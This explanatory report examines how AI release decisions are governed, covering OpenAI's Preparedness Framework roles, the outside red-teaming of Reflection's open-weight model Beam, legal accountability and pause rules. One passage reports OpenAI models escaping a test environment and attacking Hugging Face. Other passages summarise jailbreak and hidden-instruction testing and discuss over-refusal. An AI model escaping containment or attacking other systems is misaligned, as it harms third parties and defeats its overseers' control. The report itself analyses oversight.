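Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch even if user trials went well, and even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests and planned to let volunteers try some models early. These rules give testers more influence over launches than they had in April, but OpenAI didn't say who would give the approval.

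### Advice and decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI already had a more formal process for the most severe risks. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in the same month as the GPT-4o update, covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

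| Who | What they do | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the risks and safeguards, then makes a recommendation | No |
| The CEO, or someone the CEO designates | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | Yes |
| The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can ask for reports | Yes, the board can reverse a decision |
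| Other employees | Can report violations and request a summary of the test results | No |

The advisory group, made up of OpenAI staff, can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. It aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO designates) appoints the members for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster".

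The CEO can therefore choose the advisers, overrule them and decide how much money goes to safeguards. Only the board can overrule the CEO. According to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 article, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the board's safety committee. Sam Altman, the CEO, was no longer on it. According to the same article, OpenAI didn't name the members of the advisory group.

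Advisers without a veto can still have influence. OpenAI promises to document the group's recommendations and reasoning, with limits for highly sensitive information, so a CEO who ignored a warning would leave a written record that staff could ask about. OpenAI hasn't published a list of recommendations its leadership rejected, which would show how often the advisers make a difference.

Other companies also keep these decisions largely to themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, found that developers retained discretion at key decision points and that most had no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. It also reports that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

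Some companies involve senior people earlier. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, findings at any stage can prompt discussion in a centralised review that includes senior decision-makers throughout development and deployment. In describing this review, Meta doesn't say whether it merges separate experts. At a company that did, a review during development could examine the experts before anyone merged them, if someone thought the merge important enough to raise.

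### Outside testing of Beam

Reflection used its own Open Safety Framework to decide whether Beam posed severe risks. It rated the model "Limited", the rating it needed for release, in four areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. "Limited" means the model doesn't materially help attackers more than defenders, and doesn't materially add to the threats from comparable models whose parameters are already public.

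Reflection hired several companies to test the model before release.

| Tester | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Ran automated attacks, with up to 200 attempts per scenario | Broke fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but most of those in other areas |
| Irregular | Set private hacking challenges | Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% by category, but it completed no full multi-step operation |
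| Handshake and Mercor | Spent 1,000 and 500 hours trying to make the model misbehave | Reflection used failures from earlier rounds in further training |

Gray Swan also covered cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content, and instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Irregular concluded that the version it tested would not materially change the cyber threat.

Reflection also ran a trial in which ten people with no scientific education used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each person had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. No laboratory work took place. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result, so Reflection treated it as one input among several.

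Handshake and Mercor tested versions of the alignment expert as well as the final model, so Reflection could compare attacks that failed against the expert with attacks that worked after distillation. It doesn't publish that comparison. It also doesn't say that any outside tester could delay or veto the release, so the testers' influence depended on what Reflection did with their findings.

The Limited rating depends partly on how Beam compares with other models. In one test, Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among 13 models. Ten of the others refused 35.9% or less. If distillation had halved Beam's refusal rate, it would still have been close to the rates of some competitors. A standard based on additional risk can therefore allow a merge to remove a lot of safety training, although Reflection also considered what the model could do when rating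 it.

Releasing a model's parameters makes a mistake harder to undo. OpenAI could return ChatGPT users to an earlier GPT-4o in about a day. Reflection can publish a corrected Beam, but it can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

### Legal responsibility

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Both concern severe risks from advanced models. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

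OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for following the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for that purpose. For details of how it decides on deployments, OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the CEO has the final say.

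A regulator would therefore know which company to contact, but not which engineer or manager had set the weight of a reward or the share of safety data. Holding the company legally responsible is sensible, since it can answer for all its staff, but does little to settle disagreements between them.

The rules partly cover training. OpenAI allows for risk assessments throughout development. For models covered by European law, it may update its report to regulators if further post-training materially changes what a model can do. Further post-training of a merged model could meet that condition if it added a dangerous ability, but almost certainly wouldn't if it only made the model more reluctant to answer harmless medical questions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the European code, also addresses catastrophic risks from both development and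 deployment.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't think the law already requires this. Even with that change, the law would address incidents such as a model attacking another company's computers, but not how much weight an integrator gives to the safety expert.

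### Stopping a model before release

One of the clearest examples of OpenAI stopping work happened before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal testing in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

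That summer, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In mid-August its largest planned RL run was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments.

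OpenAI also gave staff a rule for stopping work themselves. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule for alerts reverses the usual burden of proof. At the release gate, advisers have to convince the CEO that a model is too risky. During an alert, work stops unless staff can show that it is safe to continue, and they don't have to persuade an executive before stopping it. This rule is easier to apply because it concerns a specific event, whereas nobody could decide in 30 minutes whether a model had become slightly too cautious about medical questions.

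In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model rated Critical, a rating that requires stronger safeguards. By November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out protections for research and internal use as well as public deployment.

These controls bring safety decisions closer to training. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and says it is improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour. It lists deception, unauthorised access and models that exploit flaws in their rewards among its main concerns, but not over-refusal.

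### What the gate leaves to the integrator

Suppose an integrator is choosing between two candidate models. One refuses 93% of harmful requests and answers 74% of harmless ones, and the other refuses 89% and answers 82%. These are roughly the scores of Beam's alignment expert and of Beam itself. If neither adds much to the risk of a catastrophe, both would pass a gate designed for severe risks. The reviewers would probably see only the model the integrator chose, so the integrator would have decided how cautious the model should be.

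Release gates cover some refusals. OpenAI counts training a model to refuse high-risk tasks as a possible safeguard, so weaker refusals about biological weapons should come up in the advisory group's review. But the company also accepts other safeguards, such as monitoring use and restricting access, so a model with weaker refusals could pass if those were strong enough. Reflection has much less control over how people use downloaded copies of Beam, and users can also train those copies to stop refusing.

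Reviewers may also lack the figures they need to notice a loss of safety. OpenAI's advisory group receives reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards planned for its deployment. Neither report has to compare the model with an earlier stage of training, so a similar committee at a lab that merges experts might never learn how much the merge had reduced the model's safety.

OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode covers more of a model's everyday behaviour. Over-refusal could count as a problem with reliability or personality, although the company didn't mention it. A tester who found the next model preachy or evasive could at least object on those grounds, but the person approving the release would decide whether the objection succeeded.

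Engineers may also rely too much on a later check. Many of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed treated some problems as somebody else's concern. An integrator could do the same with a small drop in refusals because a safety committee will review the model, even if the committee looks only for catastrophic risks.

Besides testing Beam on sensitive subjects, Reflection measured everyday refusals with 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% and redirected another 1.1%, similar to the other models in the comparison. Its caution about sensitive but harmless requests therefore doesn't seem to extend to ordinary conversation.

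Reflection says that its in-house safety tests, including the conversational one, informed final launch decisions outside its framework for severe risks. Everyday refusals therefore had some bearing on the release. But the company gives no minimum scores, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the launch.

Reflection also ran these tests during training to see where safety improved or got worse, so someone at the company had figures from before and after distillation. Reflection doesn't say whether the person who approved the release saw both sets.
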